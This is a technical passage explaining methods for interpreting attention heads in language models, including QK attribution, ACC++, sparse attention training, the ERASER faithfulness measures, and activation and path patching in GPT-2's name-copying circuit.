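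Here aₛ and aₜ are the features' activations, vₛ and vₜ are their directions, and V and O are the head's value and output matrices. The term in brackets measures how strongly the head converts the source feature into the target feature. If both activations are 1, a head with an attention weight of 0.9 and a bracketed term of 0.1 has a loading of 0.09, while a head with an attention weight of 0.3 and a bracketed term of 2 has a loading of 0.6. As with token contributions, the head with the larger attention weight may matter less.

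The formula covers only neighbouring layers because influence can also pass through several heads in a row. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can go through any head or stay in the residual stream at each layer, which makes 13⁵ = 371,293 paths across five layers, not counting MLPs or intermediate positions. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and calculating influences one layer at a time. But their method does not describe the MLPs linearly, so an influence they calculate may hold only for the text being analysed.

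### Aunt Sally

In Haiku, the repetition of "Sally" depends on two groups of heads. One group attends from "Sally" to the "Aunt" just before it. The largest interaction in this attention is between a "first name" query feature and a "title preceding name" key feature, which is also active on words like "Mr." These heads copy information from "Aunt" to "Sally", so the vector at "Sally" encodes that this is an aunt's name.

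The other group works later, at the final "Aunt", and attends back to "Sally". Its scores combine a general preference for names with a specific match for names of aunts and uncles. Unlike "it attended to Sally", this explanation identifies which property of "Sally" mattered and lets us predict what should happen if that property disappears.

Kamath and colleagues tested the prediction on the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads. They reduced the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only where those heads computed their keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic names for aunts instead. The intervention did not change the heads' values, so they could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. This is good evidence that the features affected the prediction by directing attention. Kamath and colleagues suspect they had to change so many heads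 because other heads compensate.

An attention score can also have several independent causes. When the text is about "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", Haiku continues with "Sue". In the heads responsible for this prediction, a "Mary" feature on the query side interacts with a "token after Mary" feature on the key side, and the features for names of aunts and uncles interact with each other. Cross-combinations, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", contribute little. Kamath and colleagues call this account a dramatic oversimplification, because the query-side bias also favours names in general.

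### A multiple-choice question

Haiku answers "B" when asked what year World War II ended and given the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The earlier analysis showed that the letter "B" in the question directly influenced the "B" in the answer, but again it did not explain why Haiku chose that option.

Using QK attribution, Kamath and colleagues found a small set of heads whose scores depend on a "correct answer" feature at the tokens of option B. The query-side bias interacts with this feature, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the context calls for an answer to a multiple-choice question. To test this, they weakened the "correct answer" features on option B, but only on the key side. In further runs, they also strengthened the features on option A or C. They report that these experiments validated the mechanism.

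This analysis doesn't require the correct answer. The feature reflects which answer the model represents as correct, so if Haiku had wrongly output 1865, the feature would presumably have been active there and explained the mistake in the same way. But the feature doesn't explain how the model came to represent 1945 as correct. Kamath and colleagues found that features for the end of World War II were involved, but error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

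### Match and mismatch

Haiku answers "Yes" to the prompt "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues found two sets of heads that attend from the colour word to "banana", which they call concordance heads and discordance heads. They found no clear evidence that the model retrieves the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question.

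| Colour in the prompt | Effect of colour and "banana" on the concordance heads' score | Effect on the discordance heads' score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Raises it | Lowers it | Yes |
| Red | Lowers it | Raises it | No |

The two prompts get different answers because different heads copy the information from "banana". Concordance heads turn it into a feature for plausible properties, while discordance heads turn it into a feature for discordant statements. The copied information also differs somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explains the answers. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" in both prompts, so a heatmap that averages over heads could look much the same for each. This is the clearest case in which token-level attention doesn't show the reason for a prediction at all.

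In the "yellow" prompt, the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, only in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer changed to "No" at moderate strengths. Scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head could also reverse an answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a larger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a statement may have to pass several checks to count as correct, whereas one strong mismatch is enough to reject it.

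The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". A feature at "23" for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interacts with the "5" or the "6". Again, there was no clear sign that the model first computes the sum and then compares it with "23". If asked to explain its "Yes" by showing the addition, Haiku might give a plausible account of a calculation that didn't take place.

### What a list of feature pairs leaves out

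QK attribution decomposes attention scores, but a head copies from each position in proportion to its attention weight, and the softmax makes every weight depend on the scores of all positions. In our example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave "Rome" a weight of 0.665. Suppose "is" has a score of 1 only because some pair of features lowers it by 2. Without that pair, "is" would have a score of 3 and the weight of "Rome" would fall to 0.26, even though the list of pairs for "Rome" would be unchanged. A pair that adds the same amount to every score can also appear at the top of the list and have no effect on the weights. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the pairs, including negative ones, for every position, but they have to look through them by hand to find the important inhibitions.

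Their analysis also leaves out position. If a text mentions several aunts, the model should presumably repeat the most recent name, and the feature pairs for "Sally" don't explain how. Many models rotate queries and keys according to their positions, so part of the score reflects distance and doesn't come from any feature in the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues believe the method can accommodate this, but they describe it for attention without rotation.

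Autoencoder errors are harder to deal with because they have no description. When a score comes mostly from error terms, its breakdown adds up correctly but explains nothing, as happened with the inputs to the "correct answer" feature. Kamath and colleagues present their cases as first attempts, and we can't infer from a handful of successes how often the method would give a readable answer for an arbitrary text.

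### The same head on other texts

Kamath and colleagues name heads by the role they play in one prompt, and they warn that the same heads may play other roles in other prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) shows how different those roles can be. The paper's interactive tool, also called HeadVis, displays a head's attention across a large collection of texts and computes QK attributions for any pair of tokens.

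Earlier research described one of Haiku's heads as part of a mechanism for measuring line width, because it attends from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis showed two more behaviours. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". It also attends between the parts of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed a separate cluster for each of the three behaviours, so the distinction probably exists in the model and not just in a reader's interpretation.

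For individual years, QK attribution explained the head's attention as an interaction between a feature for the three-digit ending and a feature for "1". This suggests a rule that covers every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues inserted one year after another into a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The explanations of single examples had not indicated this limit, so an explanation that is right about 1776 can still give a wrong prediction for 1990.

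Luger and colleagues also returned to a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question. Across different texts, when the model is about to repeat something, the head seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant and copy it. The "correct answer" feature is one such mark. Other marks point in almost unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix brings them close together. Their best guess is that this is one general behaviour, though they aren't fully convinced. If they are right, "it attended to the correct answer" is accurate for multiple-choice questions but too narrow as a description of the head.

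A third head attends mostly between names of places and people, with no obvious pattern. To study it, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and claim that all are in one country, though one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. The head's matrices produce this difference directly. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have somewhat similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). After the head turns these vectors into queries and keys, the average is −0.47, compared with 0.01 for countries and foreign cities.

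In ordinary texts the pattern is less clear. One text about a trip to Zambia mentions Ivory Coast, and the head attends from "Ivory" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. In QK attribution, the top feature pair is an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written the Zambian feature at "a". The feature pair shows that "a" carried information about Zambia, which a heatmap column labelled "a" would not show.

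When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. This fits the idea that the head suppresses attention between things that belong together. However, the median weight across replacements with the 51 other African countries was only 0.27, so most of the fall occurs with a typical replacement, whether or not the new country matches. Suppression can account for the difference between 0.27 and 0.08, but something particular to Ivory Coast must account for the rest. Luger and colleagues say they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

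A single head may also be too small a unit to explain on its own. Jermyn and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer, letting each feature combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They took this as moderate evidence that some behaviours are spread across heads. Luger and colleagues also suspect this but know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

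### Directions taken from the head itself

QK attribution depends on a dictionary that somebody has to train for the model in question, and the dictionary behind HeadVis has 10 million features. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, proposed a method that takes its directions from the head's own matrices instead. They combine the query and key matrices into one and apply a singular value decomposition, which turns the score into a single sum:

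score = Σₖ (x · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · y)

Here x and y are the residual-stream vectors at the query and key positions, uₖ and vₖ are a pair of directions, and σₖ is the strength of their interaction. Each query-side direction interacts with only one key-side direction, so a head with 64-dimensional keys has at most 64 pairs.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, improved the method under the name ACC++. To explain one attention weight, they proceed as follows:

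1. They split the residual stream at the query or key position into the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs, plus the token's embedding.
2. They combine every such output with every direction. Each combination is a candidate signal, for example what one particular MLP wrote along u₃.
3. They estimate how much each signal affects the attention weight, using a gradient method that includes the softmax.
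4. They remove signals from the top of this ranking, recalculating the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold.

The removed signals are the explanation. Suppose the threshold is a weight of 0.4, and removing one signal lowers the score of "Rome" from 2 to 0.8 without affecting the other scores. The weight on "Rome" then falls from 0.665 to 0.374, which is below the threshold, so this signal alone would be enough to explain the attention. The calculation accounts for the competition between positions, which Kamath and colleagues have to inspect by hand. The model needs to run only once. Franco and colleagues then repeat the procedure for the heads that sent the signals to build a diagram of the whole prediction.

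They tested ACC++ on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For example, if a sentence mentions "Mary and John" and ends with "John gave the bottle to", the correct next word is "Mary". For GPT-2 small, the diagrams had an average of 85 components and 154 connections, compared with 205 and 639 for the original method. For Google's Gemma-2 2B, the number of connections fell from 7,086 to 215.

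The directions have no names, so Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from the texts where it was strongest. They counted a description as successful if it fitted those texts significantly more often than random ones. By this fairly lenient standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. A trained dictionary has an advantage here because its training favours separable features. Singular vectors are always at right angles to one another, but a model with more features than dimensions can't arrange all its features that way. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) defends the assumption that singular vectors still match features, with experiments that include a head trained to attend when particular pairs of features are present.

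The named signals can show that a head copies the right name for different reasons in different prompts. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", a GPT-2 head attends to "Kelly" because earlier heads have marked it as the second item in a parallel pair. If the correct name comes first in the pair, the same head still copies it, but receives more general signals about parallel structure.

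ACC++ can identify an MLP as the source of a signal but not explain why the MLP produced it, and its threshold rests on a rule of thumb. The removal step shows only that the attention weight would fall, not that the prediction would change. Franco and colleagues tested the effect on predictions separately by ablating sets of signals, which often measurably affected the model's performance.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the query and key matrices into learned subcomponents, each with its own typical use. In one of its examples, a head attends to a "<" partly because it is the previous token and partly because it marks a formatting boundary, while a comma receives attention only because it is the previous token.

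### Starting from a chosen feature

A researcher who suspects a particular reason for a head's attention can look for it directly. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B that attend to list items in a requested category. For the category "fruits", they multiplied each entry of the query by each entry of the key and averaged the resulting tables over many prompts, once for keys of fruits and once for keys of other items. Subtracting one average from the other removes what they share and shows which directions in the queries and keys encode that an item is a fruit. For each of five categories, one direction in the queries and one in the keys were enough.

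To test these directions, Lee and colleagues swapped the category part of the keys between an item from the requested category and another item. Much of the attention, but not all of it, moved to the other item, far more than when they swapped random directions. The heads must therefore also use something the method didn't capture.

Lee and colleagues obtained similar results for prompts that place nine objects in lettered boxes and ask where one of them is. Some heads find the box partly by the object's identity and partly by its place in the order. Exchanging both kinds of information shifted most of the attention. Because the score is linear in the query, they could also divide each box's score into contributions from identity and order, plus an unexplained remainder. In the example they show, order contributed noticeably to a wrong box's score, which might not have been visible in the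 final weights.

The size of the remainder is useful to know, and the method requires no trained dictionary. But it can find only what the researcher has thought to look for, so explaining an unexpected output on ordinary text would require a hypothesis first. It also requires thousands of purpose-built prompts, in which someone has specified which items are fruits or which box holds the jam. Those specifications are labels, like the ones a probe requires, even though nobody scores the model's answers. Lee and colleagues also trained small heads to study the method, and found that when the features needed more dimensions than a head had, the head compressed them together and the method no longer recovered them separately.

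### Retraining the model for sparser attention

Another approach is to make the model itself easier to analyse. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training existing models with a penalty on attention. They gave each pair of positions in each head a gate that is either open or closed, and a closed gate sets that pair's attention weight to exactly zero. Training minimised the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss close to a target.

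In GPT-2, only 0.22% of the possible connections remained open, with a target loss of 3.50 compared with 3.48 for the original. In OLMo-7B, a larger open model, 0.44% remained, with a target loss of 2.29 compared with 2.25. At these levels, most positions in a typical head attend to nothing, which an ordinary softmax doesn't allow.

Explanations were much smaller for the sparse GPT-2 than for the original. On a task that requires copying a letter from an earlier sequence, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse model's preference for the correct letter, compared with 61 in the original. Explaining 90% of an influence between two features took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions on average and 3.4 times fewer heads. The time to compute these attributions for one prediction fell from several hours to several minutes.

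For the text "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from "large" to the output "small" in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. The analysis agrees only partly with Kamath and colleagues' study of Haiku, which included a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), although Draye and colleagues say that the two agree. In Haiku, "opposite" features on the query side mattered most, and weakening them made the model produce synonyms of "petit". In the sparse GPT-2, "opposite" features acted mainly through the keys, and the queries depended mostly on features for bracketed text.

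The two models may solve the problem differently even if their losses are similar, and so may a model before and after retraining. An explanation of the sparse GPT-2 is therefore evidence about the original only if someone checks that the same mechanism operates there. This doesn't matter to a developer who can deploy the sparse model itself, though that model needs extra training and has a slightly higher loss. Someone who wants to know why an existing model produced a particular output has to analyse that model with all its connections.

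## Testing an attention explanation by intervening on the model

An explanation of a prediction implies that some changes would alter the prediction and others would not. If the model wrote "Italy" because of "Rome", removing "Rome" should make "Italy" less likely. If one head carried the information, disabling that head should have a similar effect. We can check either claim by comparing runs with and without the change, without knowing the correct answer. Jain and Wallace's altered attention weights and the feature edits in Haiku were both tests of this kind.

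### Deleting or keeping the highlighted words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, defined two measures that many later studies use. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its own output for the full text x, and let r be the words that an explanation highlights. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

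A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the output depends on the words it highlights, and low sufficiency, because those words are enough to produce the output. (For Huang and Chan's sufficiency scores, higher is better.) Suppose a model gives "Italy" a probability of 0.80 after "Rome, the Eternal City, is in". Four explanations might score as follows, using invented probabilities.

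| Highlighted words | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rome" | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| "the Eternal City" | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Both names | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| "is" | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.78 |

"Rome" scores hardly better than "is" on comprehensiveness, because the other name remains in the text, but sufficiency distinguishes the two. An explanation that scores well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness probably includes one clue and omits another.

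A heatmap gives every word a score but has no cutoff between the highlighted words and the rest, so DeYoung and colleagues deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, or kept only those, and averaged the results. The table shows their scores for a classifier with an attention layer and an LSTM on top of BERT.

| Ranking of words | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | Sentence pairs: comprehensiveness | Sentence pairs: sufficiency |
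|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

Attention did much better than chance on film reviews. On sentence pairs, it barely beat chance on comprehensiveness, and its top words were worse than random words at reproducing the output. LIME scored best, but it had an advantage because it removes words just as the test does. On five of the seven datasets, attention agreed best with the words that people had marked as evidence. DeYoung and colleagues see this as consistent with earlier findings that attention can be plausible without being faithful.

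The results of these tests also depend on which output is being explained. In their deletion test on GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues kept only sentences for which the model confidently predicted a content word. Without this filter, two thirds of the predictions were line breaks and punctuation, which become more likely as the context gets worse. Deleting the most relevant words would raise the probability of these outputs, so a good explanation would fail the test.

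### Whether a word counted for the answer or against it

A word can influence a prediction by supporting or opposing it. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) tests whether explanations get this direction right, a property it calls polarity consistency, for nine explanation methods across eight model architectures and six tasks. It also tests whether existing measures of faithfulness detect violations of this property.

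Intervention tests may not reveal whether an explanation has the direction of each word's effect right. Suppose an explanation gives two words equal positive scores, but removing the first lowers the output's probability by 0.30 and removing the second raises it by 0.10. If the effects add up, the pair has a comprehensiveness of 0.20, which seems good even though the second word opposed the output. Huang and Chan's measures can't detect this error at all because they use the Hellinger distance between the model's full probability distributions before and after the change. This distance is zero if nothing changes and positive otherwise, so a word that supported the output and one that opposed it can get the same score.

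Attention weights are never negative, so raw attention can only by luck pass a test of whether tokens support or oppose a prediction. Methods that set negative contributions to zero can't identify opposing tokens either.

### Ablating a head and patching in another run

Deleting words tests which parts of the input mattered, but not which heads carried their influence. To test a head, we replace its output and let the rest of the model run as usual. Three replacements are common:

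- Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of reference texts.
- Activation patching uses the head's output from a run on one other prompt, usually a matched prompt that differs only in the property under study.

Swapping one MLP's output to turn "Italy" into "France" was an example of activation patching. Patching can go in two directions. Putting a head's output from a run on "Paris is in" into a run on "Rome is in" tests whether the model needed the head's original output to prefer "Italy". Putting the head's output from the Rome run into the Paris run tests whether that output can restore "Italy" when the rest of the model is running on the Paris prompt.

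### How GPT-2 small chooses between two names

The best-known use of patching is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to" with the right name, "Alice". Franco and colleagues tested ACC++ on the same task. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was higher than the wrong name's by 3.56 on average. In the example, we can call this difference Alice's lead.

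Their matched prompts had the same grammar with three unrelated names, such as "When Carol and Dave went to the store, Emma gave a drink to". No name repeats, so nothing indicates which one should come next. They also introduced path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes. This can show whether a head affects the logits directly or works through other heads. They began at the output and went backward:

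1. They patched each head's direct route to the logits. Only a few heads near the end of the model had a large effect. Three of them raised Alice's lead, and these "Name Mover Heads" gave "Alice" an average weight of 0.59. When the researchers applied the heads' value and output matrices to the vector at a name, that name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The heads therefore copy whichever name they attend to.
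2. They patched routes into the Name Movers' queries to find out why these heads prefer "Alice". Four "S-Inhibition Heads" were responsible (S stands for the subject, "Bob"). With all four patched, the Name Movers gave less weight to "Alice" and more to the first "Bob".
3. They patched routes into the values of the S-Inhibition Heads. This led to four more heads that are active at the second "Bob". Two "Duplicate Token Heads" attend to the first "Bob". Two "Induction Heads" attend to the word after it, which they find with the help of heads that attend to the previous token.

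The early heads detect that "Bob" has occurred before, the S-Inhibition Heads pass this on to the final position, and the Name Movers copy the remaining name. The early heads mostly pass on the position of the first "Bob". When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs that encoded a different position, the drop in Alice's lead was at least 88% as large as when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

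Attention heatmaps of these heads would be misleading. The S-Inhibition Heads give the second "Bob" an average weight of 0.51, but they steer the model away from "Bob". Two "Negative Name Mover Heads" attend to "Alice" much as the Name Movers do, but they lower the logit for "Alice". Wang and colleagues speculate that making the model less confident in this way helps it avoid a large loss when it is wrong.

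The full circuit, the set of components that produce the behaviour, has 26 heads. It retained 87% of Alice's lead when the outputs of all other heads were replaced by averages from the three-name prompts. If the model works by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Alice" as well should cause errors, and it did. The model ranked "Bob" above "Alice" in 23.4% of sentences with an extra mention of "Alice", compared with 0.7% of normal sentences and 0.4% of those with an extra mention of "Bob". Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

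Their experiments show little about the MLPs. The model could still do the task after losing any one MLP except the first, but not after losing all the later ones together.

Measuring Alice's lead requires knowing which name is which, but the researchers could have used whichever name the model ranked higher instead of a label. The method does need a matched prompt, which ordinary text seldom comes with. The results are also averages over many sentences from 15 templates, so explaining the output for one particular sentence would require patching the heads in that sentence too.

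### Other heads taking over

Wang and colleagues then ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once, expecting the model to fail, but Alice's lead fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the researchers called the eight with the most direct influence "Backup Name Mover Heads". Before the ablation, four of these behaved much like ordinary Name Movers, while others attended to both names or mainly to "Bob". Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup heads result from dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so trains it to work without them.

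From this ablation alone, someone could have concluded that the Name Movers were irrelevant, just as leave-one-out can miss the importance of both names in "Rome, the Eternal City". Kadem and Zheng report a 2019 study that removed each of BERT's 144 heads in turn and found that most contributed little. A head could appear to contribute little in such a test either because it is unused or because other heads can replace it.

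Researchers can test an explanation by ablating heads in groups. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it still behaves like the full model after the same heads are removed from both. They couldn't try every group, since 26 heads can form about 67 million of them. The circuit stayed close to the model when they removed random groups or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found groups whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference.

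They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its lead was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was 0.46 away, yet the simpler circuit failed the completeness test more easily. Matching the model's output is therefore weak evidence that an explanation includes everything the model relies on.

### Contribution and causal effect

Compensation is one reason a component's contribution to an output can differ from the effect of removing it. Chen and colleagues compared the two using UNPACK, their method for dividing credit for a prediction among the model's components from a single run, without intervention. UNPACK fixes the attention weights and MLP activations at their values from that run. Starting from the output's logit, it divides each head's credit among the positions the head copied from. It then splits each share equally between the head's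 query, key and value, and passes each part back to the components that built them.

The same decomposition gives interaction scores, which measure how strongly one component influences later ones. When the later component is an attention head, the interaction score measures how much the earlier component's effect on the head's attention scores varies across positions, because only differences between attention scores affect the attention weights.

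To test these scores, Chen and colleagues subtracted a component's output from the input to all later attention layers, or to all later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. They did this in five models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. Within a layer, the rank correlation between interaction score and the drop in prediction quality was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs.

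This is a strong result for a method that needs only one run, but Chen and colleagues made the test easier by choosing five components per layer, spread across the range of scores. Components that differ widely are easier to rank than ones that are nearly equal. They also averaged the damage over 200 texts, so the correlation doesn't show how well the scores predict an ablation's effect on one output.

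The credit UNPACK assigned also agreed with path patching in the name task. When Chen and colleagues excluded the first layer (layer 0), S-Inhibition Heads were typically the largest influence on the Name Movers' queries but only the tenth largest on their keys. Layer 0 heads, when included, received high credit on every prompt, even those with no repeated name. The table gives two heads' shares of the credit for the S-Inhibition Heads' output.

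| Head | Share with a repeated name | Share without one |
|---|---|---|
| A Duplicate Token Head in layer 3 | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| A Duplicate Token Head in layer 0 | 10.8% | 14.7% |

Chen and colleagues interpret layer 0 as a kind of bias, a nearly constant contribution that doesn't depend on the task. They recommend comparing prompts with and without the task, since components that matter for the task should lose credit when it is absent. However, the layer-0 head in the table belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, so constant credit doesn't prove that a head is irrelevant to the task. A head may write a similar amount into the stream on both prompts but differ in what it writes.

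A head's contribution is measured in a single run, so it can differ from the head's causal effect, which is the difference between two runs. If a head adds 3 to the logits of both "Alice" and "Bob", its contribution to "Alice" is large, but removing it leaves the difference between the two logits unchanged. If another head adds 3 to "Alice" alone, and backup heads add 2.8 when it is missing, its contribution is 3 but its effect is only 0.2. The S-Inhibition Heads are the opposite case, because they have little direct influence on the logits but a large effect through the Name Movers' queries. The contribution is the better measure of what the model did in this run, since the backup heads are irrelevant to that question. Only an intervention can show whether the model would have answered differently without the head.

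### Clear attention patterns in heads that hardly matter

A head can have an attention pattern that looks like an explanation and still make little difference to the prediction. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) studied 17 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, mainly to find out whether heads that resemble human brain activity matter for a model's performance. After three solved examples, the models had to continue a sequence such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the next word is "risk".

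Two attention patterns recurred. Novelty heads attend to the word that occurs only once, and repetition heads attend to the repeated words. In five of the eight kinds of sequence, the word that occurs once is also the answer, so a heatmap of a novelty head would seem to show the model finding the answer. People doing a version of the task with icons tended to look at the same places, which makes that interpretation even more persuasive.

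Pinier and colleagues identified a third group, function-vector heads, by their effects instead of their attention. They took a head's average output on intact prompts, patched it into prompts with a scrambled pattern, and measured how much of the right answer's probability this restored. For most models, they estimated this effect from gradients to save computation. In Llama 3.1-70B, the estimate and actual patching shared 95% of their top 20 heads.

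They then zero-ablated increasing numbers of heads from each group, starting with those that best fit the group, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from ablating the same number of random heads.

| Heads removed | Largest average loss beyond random removal | Share of all heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Repetition heads | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
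| Novelty heads | No more than 0.3 points | – |

Removing novelty heads usually did less damage than removing random ones. In Llama 3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, accuracy was 71.5% with every head in place. It fell to 63.5% without the top 800 novelty heads and to below 50% after the typical random removal. Without the top 800 function-vector heads it fell to zero, and removing just 125 of these brought it below the 25% expected from guessing. Pinier and colleagues tried eight more tasks in this model and found none that the novelty heads specialised in. On seven of them, removing novelty heads did less damage than the typical random removal.

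Function-vector heads also attended to the answer word in the same five kinds of sequence, so where a head attended didn't show whether the model depended on it. This is better evidence against reading heatmaps than the early BiLSTM experiments, because these experiments used large transformers and changed whole heads, including what they copy.

The experiment still has limits. Removing the function-vector heads unsurprisingly reduced accuracy, since the researchers chose those heads for their effect on the correct answer. Pinier and colleagues also accept that removing heads may have little effect because other heads do the same work. This seems a serious possibility for the novelty heads, because nearly half of all heads fit the novelty pattern to some degree. The random heads may have come from more important layers, which a comparison within layers would have ruled out. Finally, the experiment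 needed correct answers because it measured accuracy. Counting how often the model changed its answer would have avoided this requirement.

### Inputs unlike any seen in training

Deletion tests share a weakness with leave-one-out, because the output may change only because an input such as "Rome in" is strange. Random rankings provide a partial check, since deleting random words also produces strange inputs, but some deletions make a text stranger than others.

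Huang and Chan take their random blanking from an earlier proposal, whose sufficiency test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score and replaces each of the others with a vector of zeros. They noticed that this favours methods that give higher scores overall. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. Both methods rank the words identically, but the first keeps 1.5 words on average and the second only 1.07, so the first may look more faithful just because it keeps more of the text.

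Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. For a target of one half, α is 1 for the first method and 0.5 for the second, which makes the two sets of scores identical. They repeat the test for targets between 0 and 1. This makes comparisons between methods fairer, but the inputs are still abnormal, because an ordinary language model never sees zero vectors in place of words during training.

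Huang and Chan also distinguish two ways to run the test. Dynamic routing lets the model recompute its attention weights after the deletion, while fixed routing keeps the original weights, so only the copied content changes. The two can give opposite results. In our last-layer example, "Rome" raised the logit of "Italy" through its value but lowered it overall by taking weight away from "is", so it would appear to support "Italy" under fixed routing and oppose it under dynamic routing.

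Madsen and colleagues propose solving the problem during training. They require a faithful explanation to have agreement, meaning that it predicts the effect of an intervention within a stated tolerance before anyone carries it out, and validity, meaning that the model was trained on such interventions. Their Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore words replaced by a mask token. The share of masked words varies from none to all during training, so a text with "Rome" masked is an ordinary input.

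Masking words in a model trained to fill in blanks is the most direct answer to the objection about strange inputs, but it changes what the test measures. Such a model treats a mask as an unknown word, not as the absence of a word. If we mask "Rome" in "Rome, the Eternal City, is in", the model can infer the city from the rest, so the measured effect will be small. Even with valid inputs, tests can disagree, because the effects of masking "Rome" and "the Eternal City" separately may not add up to the effect of masking both.

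The approach also requires a model built for the purpose. Madsen and colleagues, who work for the company that developed Steerling-8B, report that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. They note that masking can be added when fine-tuning an existing model. The explanations would then describe the retrained model and not necessarily the original, as with the sparse version of GPT-2.

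### Results that depend on the replacement

Ablating a head, like deleting a word, requires choosing something to put in its place. Suppose a head adds 4.0 to a logit on average and 4.3 in the run we want to explain. Zero ablation removes all 4.3, while mean ablation removes only the 0.3 specific to this text. Later components may rely on the constant 4.0, so zero ablation can disrupt them in ways unrelated to the information the head carried. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and chose mean ablation.

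An average also depends on the texts used to compute it. If Wang and colleagues had averaged over their task sentences, which all repeat a name, the average would still have encoded the repetition, and a Duplicate Token Head might have seemed unimportant. They instead averaged over sentences with three different names, which removed that information but preserved the grammar. Pinier and colleagues used zero ablation, so some of the damage they measured, both for random heads and for the groups they studied, may come from the loss of constant outputs.

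No replacement is correct for every purpose, so it is better to include the replacement in the claim. "This head mattered" is incomplete without it, just as "this word mattered" was incomplete without an alternative output. A complete claim would be "If this head's output had been replaced with its output from the three-name sentence, the model would no longer have preferred Alice", which anyone with access to the model can check.

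## Estimating from attention whether an answer is wrong

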